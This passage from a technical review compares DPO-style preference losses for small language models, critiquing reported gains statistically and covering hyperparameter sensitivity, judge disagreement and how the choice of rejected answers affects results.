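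APO-hinge-zero goes further by eventually penalizing the length shortcut. Its loss is 2 − 20u until the chosen answer's hinge term reaches zero at u = 0.033. After that, the loss is 1 + 10u, so making every token likelier raises it. This penalty comes from the separate hinge on the rejected answer, not from focusing training on harder pairs. If the loss applies β twice, the penalty starts only at u = 0.33, when every token is about 40% likelier.

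All of this requires pairs to reach the margin, and Yao and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 few did, and that the hinge loss then behaved much like the original sigmoid loss and did not thin out gradients as intended. This contradicts their later claim that length-driven pairs saturate early in training. The two may be reconcilable, since the first observation comes from initial experiments and a minority of very uneven pairs could pass the margin while most do not. But the paper gives no count of such pairs in the final runs.

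The explanation is even harder to accept because Margin-Sigmoid also drops pairs once the model has learned them, and Yao and colleagues blame its poor results on this. Dropping easy pairs could help with one loss and hurt with another if the thresholds differ enough, but they would need to show where each threshold fell.

They leave the test to future work, where they plan to measure what share of pairs is still active at different answer lengths, vary β and m, and compare the hinge with an explicit length penalty. A simpler control would be to train with m so large that every pair stays active. If the length-controlled win rate rose just as much, hard-example mining could not be the reason. The effect is also small, about 1.4 points, so chance remains a plausible explanation.

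### Optimal transport: sorting rewards across a batch

The losses so far compare a chosen answer with the rejected answer to the same prompt. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduces AOT, which compares whole sets of answers instead. The goal is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the chosen answers' log-ratios exceed the rejected ones' at every rank (lowest against lowest, median against median, and so on).

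To train towards it, AOT sorts the chosen log-ratios in a batch of n, sorts the rejected ones separately, and matches them by rank. With u₍ᵢ₎ and v₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest value in each list, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ( β(u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎) )

Optimal transport is the problem of matching two sets at the lowest total cost. When the items are single numbers and the cost is convex, as it is here, matching them by rank minimizes that cost, so finding the match only requires sorting. The gradient has the same form as DPO's, with the order held fixed during each step.

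Here are four invented pairs partway through training, with β = 0.1. The weights are the σ factors on each chosen answer.

| Pair | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Difference within the pair | DPO weight | Rejected log-ratio matched by AOT | AOT weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −15 | 35 | 0.03 | 15 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.38 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0.38 | −5 | 0.38 |
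| 4 | −10 | 15 | −25 | 0.92 | −15 | 0.38 |

After sorting, every chosen log-ratio is 5 above its match, so the batch already satisfies the dominance condition. The average AOT loss is 0.47, against 0.89 for DPO. Yet in pair 4, the chosen answer's log-ratio is 25 below the rejected answer's. DPO gives that pair the most weight and pair 1 almost none, while AOT weights all the pairs equally. This limits the damage if pair 4 is mislabelled, but if the label is right and the pair is just difficult, AOT does less than half as much as DPO to correct it.

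The example uses the unpaired form of AOT, which also works when chosen and rejected answers belong to different prompts. The paired form instead computes a gap for each pair, the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, under both the policy and the reference policy, and sorts the two lists of gaps. If training has not changed the order of the pairs, each pair is matched with itself and the loss is identical to DPO's. Suppose the four pairs had gaps of −120, −20, 15 and 50 under the reference policy. Adding the differences from the table gives policy gaps of −85, −15, 20 and 25. The order is the same, so paired AOT and DPO would take the same step.

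Batch size matters for both forms. Hugging Face notes that TRL sorts within the batch on each GPU and that larger batches help. Melnyk and colleagues also found that larger batches help, using up to 35 samples per GPU on models of about 7 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues used a batch size of 8. Accumulating gradients over several batches does not enlarge the sort, because TRL sorts each batch separately.

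This weakens Yao and colleagues' explanation of why AOT did well on a 0.5B model. They argue that small models cannot average out noisy gradients internally, and that AOT helps by combining signals from the entire data distribution. But with a batch size of 8, AOT combined signals from only eight pairs at a time, and DPO also averages its gradient over each batch. They did not measure gradient noise under either loss. It is also unclear which form of AOT they trained, because their printed objective compares the policy's rewards on chosen answers with the reference policy's rewards on rejected ones, which matches neither of Melnyk and colleagues' forms. If they used the paired form, many of its steps may have been close to DPO's.

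Melnyk and colleagues also compared a logistic penalty with a squared hinge and a squared error, all with β = 0.01, and the logistic penalty did best. In the logistic penalty β scales the log-ratio difference, but in the other two it is the margin. By their formulas, the squared hinge had no gradient once the difference passed 0.01, and the squared error pushed larger differences back towards 0.01. The model could learn little from either, so the result is weak evidence about whether a hinge with a sensible margin would do worse.

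## Do the modified losses beat plain DPO on small models?

The formulas give some reason to expect that an anchored or hinge loss would suit a small model, but experiments so far don't show that either beats plain DPO. The measured gains are small, and chance, learning rate and the choice of judge can each produce differences at least as large.

### APO-hinge-zero at 0.5 billion parameters

Yao and colleagues started every run from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that already follows instructions. They trained it for three epochs with each loss, which took about eight hours per model, then tested each resulting model on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers against those of text-davinci-003. The last column of the table shows how many points the length correction takes off each model's score.

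| Loss | Win rate (%) | Difference from DPO | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Points lost to length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.02 | +1.61 | 17.07 | 18.95 |
| AOT | 35.92 | +1.51 | 14.96 | 20.96 |
| DPO-hinge | 34.60 | +0.19 | 16.37 | 18.23 |
| DPO | 34.41 | 0 | 15.02 | 19.39 |
| APO-hinge-zero, Softplus version | 34.10 | −0.31 | 12.67 | 21.43 |
| APO-zero | 34.02 | −0.39 | 15.68 | 18.34 |
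| None (starting model) | 32.92 | −1.49 | 16.39 | 16.53 |
| EXO (another DPO variant) | 31.22 | −3.19 | 13.15 | 18.07 |
| Margin-Sigmoid | 31.11 | −3.30 | 13.91 | 17.20 |

APO-hinge-zero had the highest score on both win rates. The paper's headline result is that it beat APO-zero, the loss it modifies, by 2.0 points, but it beat plain DPO by only 1.6. Yao and colleagues write that hinge losses consistently scored higher than their smooth counterparts, but they base this on two comparisons, and in one of them DPO-hinge and DPO differed by 0.2 points. Margin-Sigmoid, which also has a hard cut-off, finished last, below the model before training.

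Preference training looks much less useful after length correction. DPO lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.4 points, and APO-hinge-zero was the only loss to raise it, by 0.7 points. Yao and colleagues interpret this as APO-hinge-zero reducing the starting model's reliance on length to win. But the correction lowers APO-hinge-zero's score by 19.0 points, compared with 16.5 for the starting model and 18.3 for APO-zero. By this rough measure, APO-hinge-zero relies on length more than either of them, and its length-controlled score is higher because its score before correction was higher.

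Even at face value, the gains close little of the gap with larger models. Yao and colleagues note that larger models reach about 90% on the same benchmark. The starting model scored 57 points lower, and the best loss raised its score by 3 points.

### Is a two-point lead more than chance?

Yao and colleagues report an error of about 1.7 points on each win rate, which matches the standard error estimated earlier. If the errors in two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is

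√(1.7² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.4 points

The 2.0-point lead over APO-zero is smaller than that. Two equally good models would differ by at least 2.0 points about 40% of the time. They would differ by at least 1.6 points, the lead over DPO, about half the time, and by at least 3.1 points, the gain over the starting model, about 20% of the time.

On this assumption, the differences in the table are consistent with chance. If nine equally good models were each measured with an independent error of 1.7 points, the best and worst scores would differ by 5.0 points on average. In the table, they differ by 4.9.

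However, all nine models answered the same instructions, so their errors are not independent. An instruction that is hard for one version of a 0.5B model is probably hard for the others, and this shared difficulty cancels when we compare two models. A paired test takes advantage of this. For each instruction, it subtracts the judge's preference for one model from its preference for the other, then checks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across instructions, the standard error becomes

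1.7 · √(2(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, still too large for the 2.0-point lead over APO-zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. That would require a ρ of at least 0.82.

A lead of 2.0 points means about 16 more wins out of 805 instructions. Assuming for simplicity that the judge always declares a clear winner, the lead would be significant only if the two models' results differed on no more than about 68 instructions, for instance if APO-hinge-zero alone won 42 and APO-zero alone won 26. The results on the other 737 would have to match, which is a lot of agreement to expect from two separately trained models. Anyone who has the judge's verdict on each instruction could check how often the results matched without retraining either model.

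A paired test would still treat the two trained models as fixed. The paper gives one score for each loss, so it can't show how much that score would change if the training pairs came in a different order. Estimating this requires several runs per loss with different random seeds.

Comparing APO-hinge-zero directly with DPO would also require many more instructions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their win rates against text-davinci-003 imply that APO-hinge-zero would beat DPO about 51.8% of the time. Detecting an advantage that small with 80% probability would take about 6,000 comparisons.

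### Unknown preference data and light tuning

The paper does not name the preference data set, so a reader can't tell whether much stronger models wrote the chosen answers or how far the two answers in each pair differed in quality. The experiment therefore cannot show that a modified loss makes up for a wide training gap.

Tuning also differed between the losses. Yao and colleagues mostly used standard or recommended settings for existing methods and lightly tuned their own losses by intuition. They warn that some methods may have run with poor settings, which could have helped or hurt their own losses.

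On MT-Bench, the advantage of APO-hinge-zero mostly disappears. Yao and colleagues describe it as strong in science and engineering questions, good in the humanities and average in other categories. AOT did best in writing but less well in coding and information extraction. They show these results in radar charts without listing scores. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as assumed earlier, the average of a category's 20 replies has a standard error of about 0.6 points on the 10-point scale. A model tested on eight categories can easily look strong in one or two by luck.

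### Twenty losses at 1.5 billion parameters

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran a much larger comparison on the same model family. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li trained Qwen2.5-Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each method and the same code and data for all 100 runs. Li tested the models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems with known answers, so the results don't depend on a judge's preferences.

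Here are the losses most relevant to small models, with the accuracy averaged over the five seeds:

| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
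| APO | 48.07 | 2.73 | −1.70 | 0.32 |
| EXO | 47.52 | 2.92 | −2.24 | 0.21 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the loss were no different from DPO. Among 19 comparisons, at least one p-value will often fall below 0.05 by luck, so Li divided the threshold by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026. Only SimPO met that threshold, and it was worse than DPO.

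The hinge and APO rows come closest to testing Yao and colleagues' approach, though neither is APO-hinge-zero. The hinge loss scored almost exactly the same as DPO, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.3 points worse to 3.5 points better, so a moderate gain is still possible. APO scored 1.7 points below DPO, with an interval from 5.4 points worse to 2.0 points better. Li doesn't say whether this was APO-zero or APO-down, so the result is hard to use. Hugging Face preferred APO-zero for its 3B model SmolLM3 after testing it on instruction following, so the best loss may also depend on the task.

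Li's finding that none of 20 variants beat DPO does not show that the variants are equally good, because the test could reliably detect only large differences. Li claims that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. A standard power calculation gives about 20%, and only about 2% at the stricter threshold that Li applied. An 80% chance at that threshold requires a difference of about 3.4 standard deviations, or 7 to 8 points for losses that vary as much between seeds as DPO did. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points could therefore be real and still fail the test.

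ORPO and DPOP, the top two of all 20 losses, both explicitly support the chosen answer's probability, as some small-model researchers think a loss should. DPOP usually stands for DPO-Positive, although Li describes it only as preference-weighted. Their high ranking fits the earlier account of likelihood displacement. But the pattern was picked out after seeing the results, and chance could easily have changed the order in the table.

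Li found that the training software ignored the seed when shuffling data, so runs that should have differed were identical. Li fixed the bug and repeated the main comparisons, but reports that in the 20-loss study, 12 losses still ended with the same training loss on all five seeds. Identical runs should also produce identical test scores, yet the table shows some variation in test scores for every loss. Until this discrepancy is explained, the p-values are best treated as approximate.

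The test may be a poor measure of preference learning. With two variants, SPPO and CalDPO, the training loss rose to extreme values, up to 84 in one case, yet both models scored above 52%, better than DPO. Training had apparently gone wrong, so much of their gain may come from something simpler than learning the preferences, such as writing the final answer in the required format.

Differences between training methods almost disappeared on tests outside the training task. Li compared five of the 1.5B models, trained with supervised fine-tuning, SimPO, KTO, DPO and an online reinforcement learning method. Their scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The MATH range was smaller than the standard error of a single score. Averaged over three general reasoning tests, every trained model scored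 within 0.3 points of the starting model.

The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems rather than from a strong teacher, so there was hardly any gap between the chosen answers and what the model could already write. The study is therefore a fairly clean test of the losses, but it doesn't test whether a loss can compensate for chosen answers that are far better than the model's own.

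### Does SimPO's ranking reverse at 7 billion parameters?

Li also trained models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with fewer methods. At 0.5B, the size that Yao and colleagues used, DPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 19.6% to 34.0%. IPO and KTO, which use quite different losses, reached 34.5% and 33.8%, both within half a standard error of DPO. SimPO reached only 26.1%. So a 0.5B model can gain a good deal from DPO when it learns a narrow task from its own answers.

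At 7B, SimPO came first instead of last. Li calls this a complete ranking inversion caused by model size. However, Li also published scores under flexible marking, and these lead to a different conclusion. Strict marking counts an answer only if it appears in the required format, while flexible marking also accepts other formats. The 1.5B figures below come from before the seed fix.

| Method | 1.5B, strict (%) | 1.5B, flexible (%) | 7B, strict (%) | 7B, flexible (%) |
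|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible marking, DPO comes first at 7B and SimPO drops to fourth of the five. Flexible marking is also imperfect. It lowers SimPO's score, perhaps because the model keeps writing after the correct answer and the software picks up a later number. But since the ranking changes with the marking rule, it is weak evidence of which loss taught the model more mathematics. SimPO's lead over DPO under strict marking is also only 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 if we treat the scores as independent.

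Format has an even larger effect at 3B. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under flexible marking. In the original run, DPO raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score to 42.9%. A reader who saw only the strict scores would think training had improved the model's arithmetic.

The effect of model size also can't be cleanly separated from that of the training method. Li updated all the weights in the models up to 3B, but trained the 7B models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. As a check, Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA and found almost the same scores as with full training. But two of the three scores match to the second decimal place, which is surprising for two different training methods. The check would be more convincing if someone repeated it.

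SimPO's poor results on small models may be partly due to its settings. Li lists β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5. To reach that margin, the chosen answer's average token would have to be about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's, compared with 1.65 times under SimPO's typical settings. Training would therefore keep widening the gap on nearly every pair with about the same strength. That could easily damage a small model, because SimPO has no reference policy to limit how far the model drifts. The settings can't be the whole explanation, since they worked at 7B under strict marking.

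### Other results on small models

ORPO has done well elsewhere at this scale. *RL Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project by de Bruijn, Liu and Jayram, compared it with DPO, KTO and two reinforcement learning methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using UltraFeedback preference pairs. ORPO consistently beat the other methods. A course project is weak evidence, but the result agrees with Li's ranking on a different kind of data. However, ORPO did far worse than DPO on Llama-3.2-3B in the experiment described earlier.

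ORPO also combines supervised fine-tuning with the preference loss, so comparing it with DPO partly compares how much supervised fine-tuning each model gets. In Li's rerun at 1.5B, supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's reference solutions reached 54.4%, compared with 49.1% for DPO on the model's own attempts. ORPO's advantage might therefore come from its supervised fine-tuning term, which a developer could also add to DPO.

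martimfasantos (2025) claims in the readme for a code repository, *DPO-γ & SLiC-DPO*, that the two losses in the title substantially improve on DPO for small models. These are the developer's claims about their own methods, so they are weak evidence until someone tests them independently.

Experiments in this field commonly use few seeds and little tuning. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) tests DPO with several reference policies instead of one on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The experiments used three seeds on one data set and five on another, with 5,000 training examples and no full search over β or the learning rate. The paper recommends checking its conclusions with many more seeds.

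### Learning rate and β can matter more than the loss

A modified loss can look better than DPO because DPO ran with unsuitable settings. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the settings matter by varying plain DPO's learning rate and β on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model first went through the same supervised fine-tuning, then trained for one epoch on about 259,000 preference pairs.

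At 4B, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points on Elo, a rating scale from chess. With that lead, the best version would beat the worst about 84.5% of the time. DPO improved on the supervised model by 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below where it had started.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues report a rise from 34.0% with APO-zero to 36.0% with APO-hinge-zero, which corresponds to about 15 Elo points. The two studies differ in model size, data and benchmark, and a 0.5B model may be less sensitive to its settings than a 4B model. But even if settings mattered only a tenth as much at 0.5B, they could account for the whole difference between the losses.

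The best settings also changed with model size. Mahadik and colleagues tested each model on four chat benchmarks, where another model judges the answers, and seven static benchmarks with fixed answers. The table gives the best learning rate in millionths, followed by β. An asterisk marks a learning rate at the edge of the range they tried, so the true optimum could lie outside that range.

| Model size | All benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
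|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, β = 0.01 | 8*, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8*, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.02 | 8*, β = 0.01 |
| 4B | 2, β = 0.01 | 0.4*, β = 0.01 | 2, β = 0.01 |
| 8B | 1, β = 0.01 | 0.4*, β = 0.01 | 4*, β = 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4*, β = 0.02 |

On the chat benchmarks, the best learning rate at 0.6B was 20 times the best rate at 4B and above. Using a larger model's learning rate could therefore leave a small model badly undertrained. Mahadik and colleagues also ranked the nine combinations of settings they had tried at every size. The rankings at 0.6B and 1.7B were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). Every correlation between these two models and the three larger ones was negative, so settings that worked well for the larger models tended to work poorly for the small ones.

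The choice of learning rate may affect both comparisons of losses. Li used 1e-6 for every method at every size. Yao and colleagues mostly used standard or recommended settings and don't report the learning rate. If the rate was too low for a 0.5B model, training would have left the model near its starting point, where all the losses behave much alike. A loss could then win just because it happened to take larger effective steps, even if its shape was no better.

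The best β is also uncertain. Mahadik and colleagues found that 0.01, the lowest value in their main experiments, gave plain DPO its best overall score at every model size. Li used 0.1 for DPO, and Hugging Face found 0.1 best for APO-zero on SmolLM3. These results don't necessarily conflict, because β plays a different role in each loss, as the earlier formulas show. For the same reason, comparing the losses at the same β isn't fair.

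A developer can't use the DPO loss on held-out pairs to choose between settings. At 0.6B, the settings with the lowest held-out loss gave the worst chat results of any tried. The share of training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was a useful signal on the small models, and it takes little compute to measure. Among runs with the same β, its correlation with the overall score was 0.95 at 0.6B and 1.00 at 1.7B. However, each comparison included only a few learning rates, and the relationship did not hold at larger sizes.

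When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared combinations on a different preference data set, UltraFeedback, the same settings worked best at the smallest size, 0.6B. At 8B and 14B, the best settings for one data set were the worst for the other.

All these results come from one training run per combination of settings, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A difference of 295 Elo points is unlikely to disappear with more runs, but the exact best settings might well change.

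### When two judges disagree about a 0.6B model

Automatic judges may not be able to reliably rank versions of a model as small as 0.6B. Mahadik and colleagues had Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B separately judge the same answers, then compared how each judge ranked the nine combinations of settings, averaged over the four chat benchmarks. The judges largely agreed for models of 1.7B and larger, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, but at 0.6B the correlation was −0.27.

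A correlation of −0.27 across only nine ranked items is compatible with no relationship, so it doesn't show that the judges had opposite preferences. But it is very hard to reconcile with their close agreement at larger model sizes. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's answers may have been too similar for the judges to tell apart.

Agreement at 0.6B also varied by benchmark. It was 0.53 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, 0.27 on AlpacaEval, −0.17 on MT-Bench and −0.73 on the Elo ratings. On AlpacaEval, the two judges' top fives shared three settings, barely more than the average of 2.8 expected if each judge had picked five of the nine at random.

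Yao and colleagues tested a 0.5B model on AlpacaEval with a single judge. At 0.6B, the settings that judges could not rank reliably differed by up to a factor of four in both learning rate and β. Replacing one loss with a close relative may well change the model less than that, so a different judge could put DPO ahead of APO-hinge-zero, even with the same answers to the same instructions. The earlier finding that three judges ranked five models in the same order does little to rule this out, because those models differed far more in ability than two versions of one 0.5B model.

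Longer benchmarks or more careful statistics would not fix this. A paired test on 10,000 instructions could establish that GPT-4 Turbo prefers one loss's answers and that another judge just as reliably prefers the other's. Mahadik and colleagues recommend having people assess the answers as well when two judges disagree and the decision is consequential.

### What it would take to rank losses at this size

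A fair comparison would tune each loss separately, repeat the best settings with many seeds and use at least two judges. The number of seeds depends on how much results vary between runs. If the standard deviation were 2.3 points, as for DPO in Li's study, then detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability would take about 21 runs per loss. (This borrows a figure from a maths test at 1.5B, so the number for AlpacaEval at 0.5B could be quite different.)

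This would be affordable. On UltraFeedback, Mahadik and colleagues took about 52 hours on H100 GPUs to train their 0.6B model nine times. At that rate, trying nine settings each for DPO and APO-hinge-zero, then repeating the best setting of each with 20 more seeds, would take 58 runs and about 335 hours. Training would cost about $1,000 at Li's assumed price of $3 an hour, and evaluation with two judges would probably cost slightly more than the training.

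Developers could use less compute for tuning by stopping most runs early. At 0.6B, the ranking of settings after 30% of training correlated strongly with the final ranking (0.85).

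## Which preference pairs suit a model far below its teacher?

The choice of preference pairs can affect DPO's results far more than the changes to the loss described so far. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained one 8B model with DPO on different answers to the same prompts. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 25.8% to 36.5%, depending on the answers.

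Researchers disagree about what the pairs should contain. Some seek the best available chosen answers. Others use the failures of the student (the model in training) as rejected answers, so that it learns from its own mistakes. Researchers also disagree about how much the two answers in a pair should differ, and some recent work pairs two weak answers, one better than the other. Most of the experiments used students of 7 billion parameters or more, so applying their results to a 0.5B model is largely extrapolation.

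### One prompt, three rejected answers

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a programming example in which the prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, including lists of only negative numbers. The chosen answer is `max(xs)`, which returns −1 for [−3, −1].

In this simplified model, each answer has two features. The first is 1 if the answer picks the largest number and −1 if it picks the smallest. The second is 1 if the answer wrongly refuses to go below zero. A DPO step moves the student in the direction of the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The σ factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, so the first step is half that difference, multiplied by β and the learning rate.

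| Rejected answer | Result for [−3, −1] | Chosen minus rejected | First step | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `min(xs)` | −3 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | Pick the largest number |
| `max(0, max(xs))` | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) | Drop the floor at zero |
| Unrelated text | none | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | Pick the largest number, half as strongly |

The answer with the floor at zero is a near miss, the kind of mistake a fairly good student makes. It already picks the largest number, so the pair doesn't teach the student to do that. The pair helps a student that often adds the floor, but a student that still confuses largest and smallest learns more from a pair that rejects `min(xs)`.

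The features are hand-picked, and a real network responds to many more. Because `max(xs)` and `min(xs)` differ by one word, training on that pair could also cause likelihood displacement.

### The student's own failures against those of smaller models

In their main experiment, Cai and colleagues varied only the source of the rejected answers. The students were Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each first went through SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems, then through DPO on another 24,248 problems. GPT-4o also wrote every chosen answer. These all passed the unit tests, while every rejected answer failed at least one.

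The rejected answers came from the student after SFT, from the original Qwen model of the same size, or from a smaller Qwen model that received no further training. The table gives the percentage of correct programs when each trained student wrote four answers to each of 5,000 new problems. "More SFT" means training on only the chosen answers from the DPO stage.

| Student | Before DPO | More SFT | DPO, student's own failures | DPO, failures of the original same-size model | DPO, failures of smaller models |
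|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

In all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller model, the smaller model was a better source than either same-size one. DPO made the 7B and 14B students worse when it used their own failures, so a developer who tried only that recipe would conclude that DPO doesn't work on this task. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found that DPO lowered their student's score when they used Stronger Preferred pairs, which likewise set a stronger model's answers against the student's own.

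Part of the gap depends on sampling. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable token, DPO on the 14B student's own failures raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 63.3%, close to the 63.6–64.4% it reached with smaller models' failures. At 72B, the original model's failures gave 68.3%, in the middle of the range from smaller models' failures. Training on a model's own failures may therefore have made its samples more erratic without making its greedy answers worse. Lowering the probability of a model's likely answers would flatten its distribution, which fits this pattern.

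The advantage also appeared in mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chosen answers. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the 14B student scored 83.2% when the rejected answers were failures from a 3B Qwen model and 81.3% when they were failures from the original 14B model. Failures from Llama-3.2-3B, from another model family, gave 84.6%. Results on 60 harder competition problems are too noisy to rank the sources of rejected answers. The 7B student scored 22.9% there with failures from a 1.5B model and 11.7% with failures from a 3B model. On four outside programming benchmarks, training with smaller models' failures did not always beat more SFT.

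Smaller models also need less computing power to write rejected answers. Cai and colleagues estimate that these models used between 0.9% and 50% of what the original same-size model would have used.

In this experiment, changing the preference pairs improved the 14B student's accuracy more than changing the loss did. Switching from DPO to RC-DPO, a variant that rescales the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers to balance them, changed accuracy under greedy decoding by −1.2 to +0.6 points, depending on the pairs. Keeping DPO and replacing the original 14B model's failures with a 3B model's raised it by 2.4 points.

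Likelihood displacement does not explain why some sources of rejected answers improved accuracy more than others. On a fixed set of 512 prompts, the chosen answers lost probability whichever model supplied the rejected answers, and the size of the drop had almost no correlation with the gain in accuracy. The 3B model's failures gave the 14B student its best score among the Qwen sources, but also one of the larger drops in the probability of chosen answers.

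### What makes a smaller model's mistakes useful?

Cai and colleagues first tested whether accuracy changes gradually as smaller models supply more of the rejected answers. For the 14B student, they randomly assigned each prompt a failure from either Llama-3.2-1B or the original 14B model. As the 1B model's share increased from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, accuracy rose from 59.73% to 61.58%, 62.04%, 62.67% and 63.28%. The first step produced about half of the total gain. Mixing in failures from Qwen2.5-3B raised accuracy in the same way, from 59.58% to 62.63%. For the 72B student, accuracy with a half-and-half mixture was between the accuracies from each source alone.

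They next asked how much of the benefit depends on matching each mistake to its problem. For each student, they took one good smaller source and paired its failures with the wrong prompts. They renamed the functions to fit the new problems and checked that the programs still failed. In a harsher version, they also shuffled the code's tokens, turning each rejected answer into a jumble of programming words. The control used gibberish of the same length.

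| Student | More SFT | Gibberish | Shuffled code | Failures from other prompts | Failures from the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Using failures from other prompts as the rejected answers kept much of the benefit, and shuffled code beat gibberish at every size. Much of these students' gain therefore can't have come from correcting specific errors. A pair whose rejected answer solves a different problem may teach the student to move away from the general style of a weaker programmer's code, but it doesn't teach a specific fix such as dropping a floor at zero. Restoring the original prompts helped most at 72B, where it added 1.2 points.

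The last test examined how probable the rejected answers were under the student's reference policy. Smaller models' failures were usually less probable than same-size models' failures, and sources whose failures were less probable tended to give better results. To separate the effect of probability from that of the source, Cai and colleagues had each source write eight answers per prompt, then selected one answer favouring low probability, one at random, and one favouring high probability. They kept only the 20,136 prompts where the three selected answers passed the same fraction of unit tests and had similar lengths.

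Low-probability choices scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than high-probability ones for all five sources, with the largest difference for the 1.5B source (63.1% against 61.9%). These effects are small. For the same student and source, scores from random choices in this test and from the main experiment's pairs differed by up to about 0.5 points, so a single comparison of this size proves little, though the agreement across five sources is more persuasive.

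Low probability is at most part of the explanation. Training with the original 14B model's low-probability failures gave a score of only 59.9%, while even the high-probability failures of smaller models gave at least 61.5%. In the main experiment, failures from the original 14B and 7B models had almost the same average probability per token under the student's reference policy, but training with the 7B model's failures gave a score 2 points higher. A larger model's failures may contain more near misses like the floor at zero, but these tests did not isolate that factor.

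### Would this work for a student below 3 billion parameters?

The smallest student in this study had 7 billion parameters, so the result is untested on smaller models. Encouragingly, the best smaller source's lead over the original same-size model grew as the students got smaller, from about 1.7 points for the 72B and 32B students to 3.1 for the 14B and 4.0 for the 7B.

Extrapolating that trend to 0.5B would be risky, though. These students had learned a good deal from the teacher before DPO began and already solved more than half of the test problems. A 0.5B model's failures are probably further from correct, so they may already provide the contrast that larger students get only from a weaker model. But a model of any size gives fairly high probability to its own answers, so if that is what makes a student's own failures unhelpful, they would remain a poor choice at 0.5B too.

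Comparing a 1.5B student trained on its own failures with one trained on a 0.5B model's failures would help decide between these explanations. Few smaller models are available for a 0.5B student. SmolLM3's developers used a 0.6B model to generate rejected answers for a 3B student, but they did not compare this with using the student's own failures.

### Two weak answers can still point the right way

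So far the chosen answers have come from a strong teacher. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model already writes.

One experiment used UltraFeedback without the answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered that 3B model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with worse ones, raised it from 57.8 to 59.0. An 8B model started at 63.9 and scored 56.1 after SFT or 64.5 after DPO.

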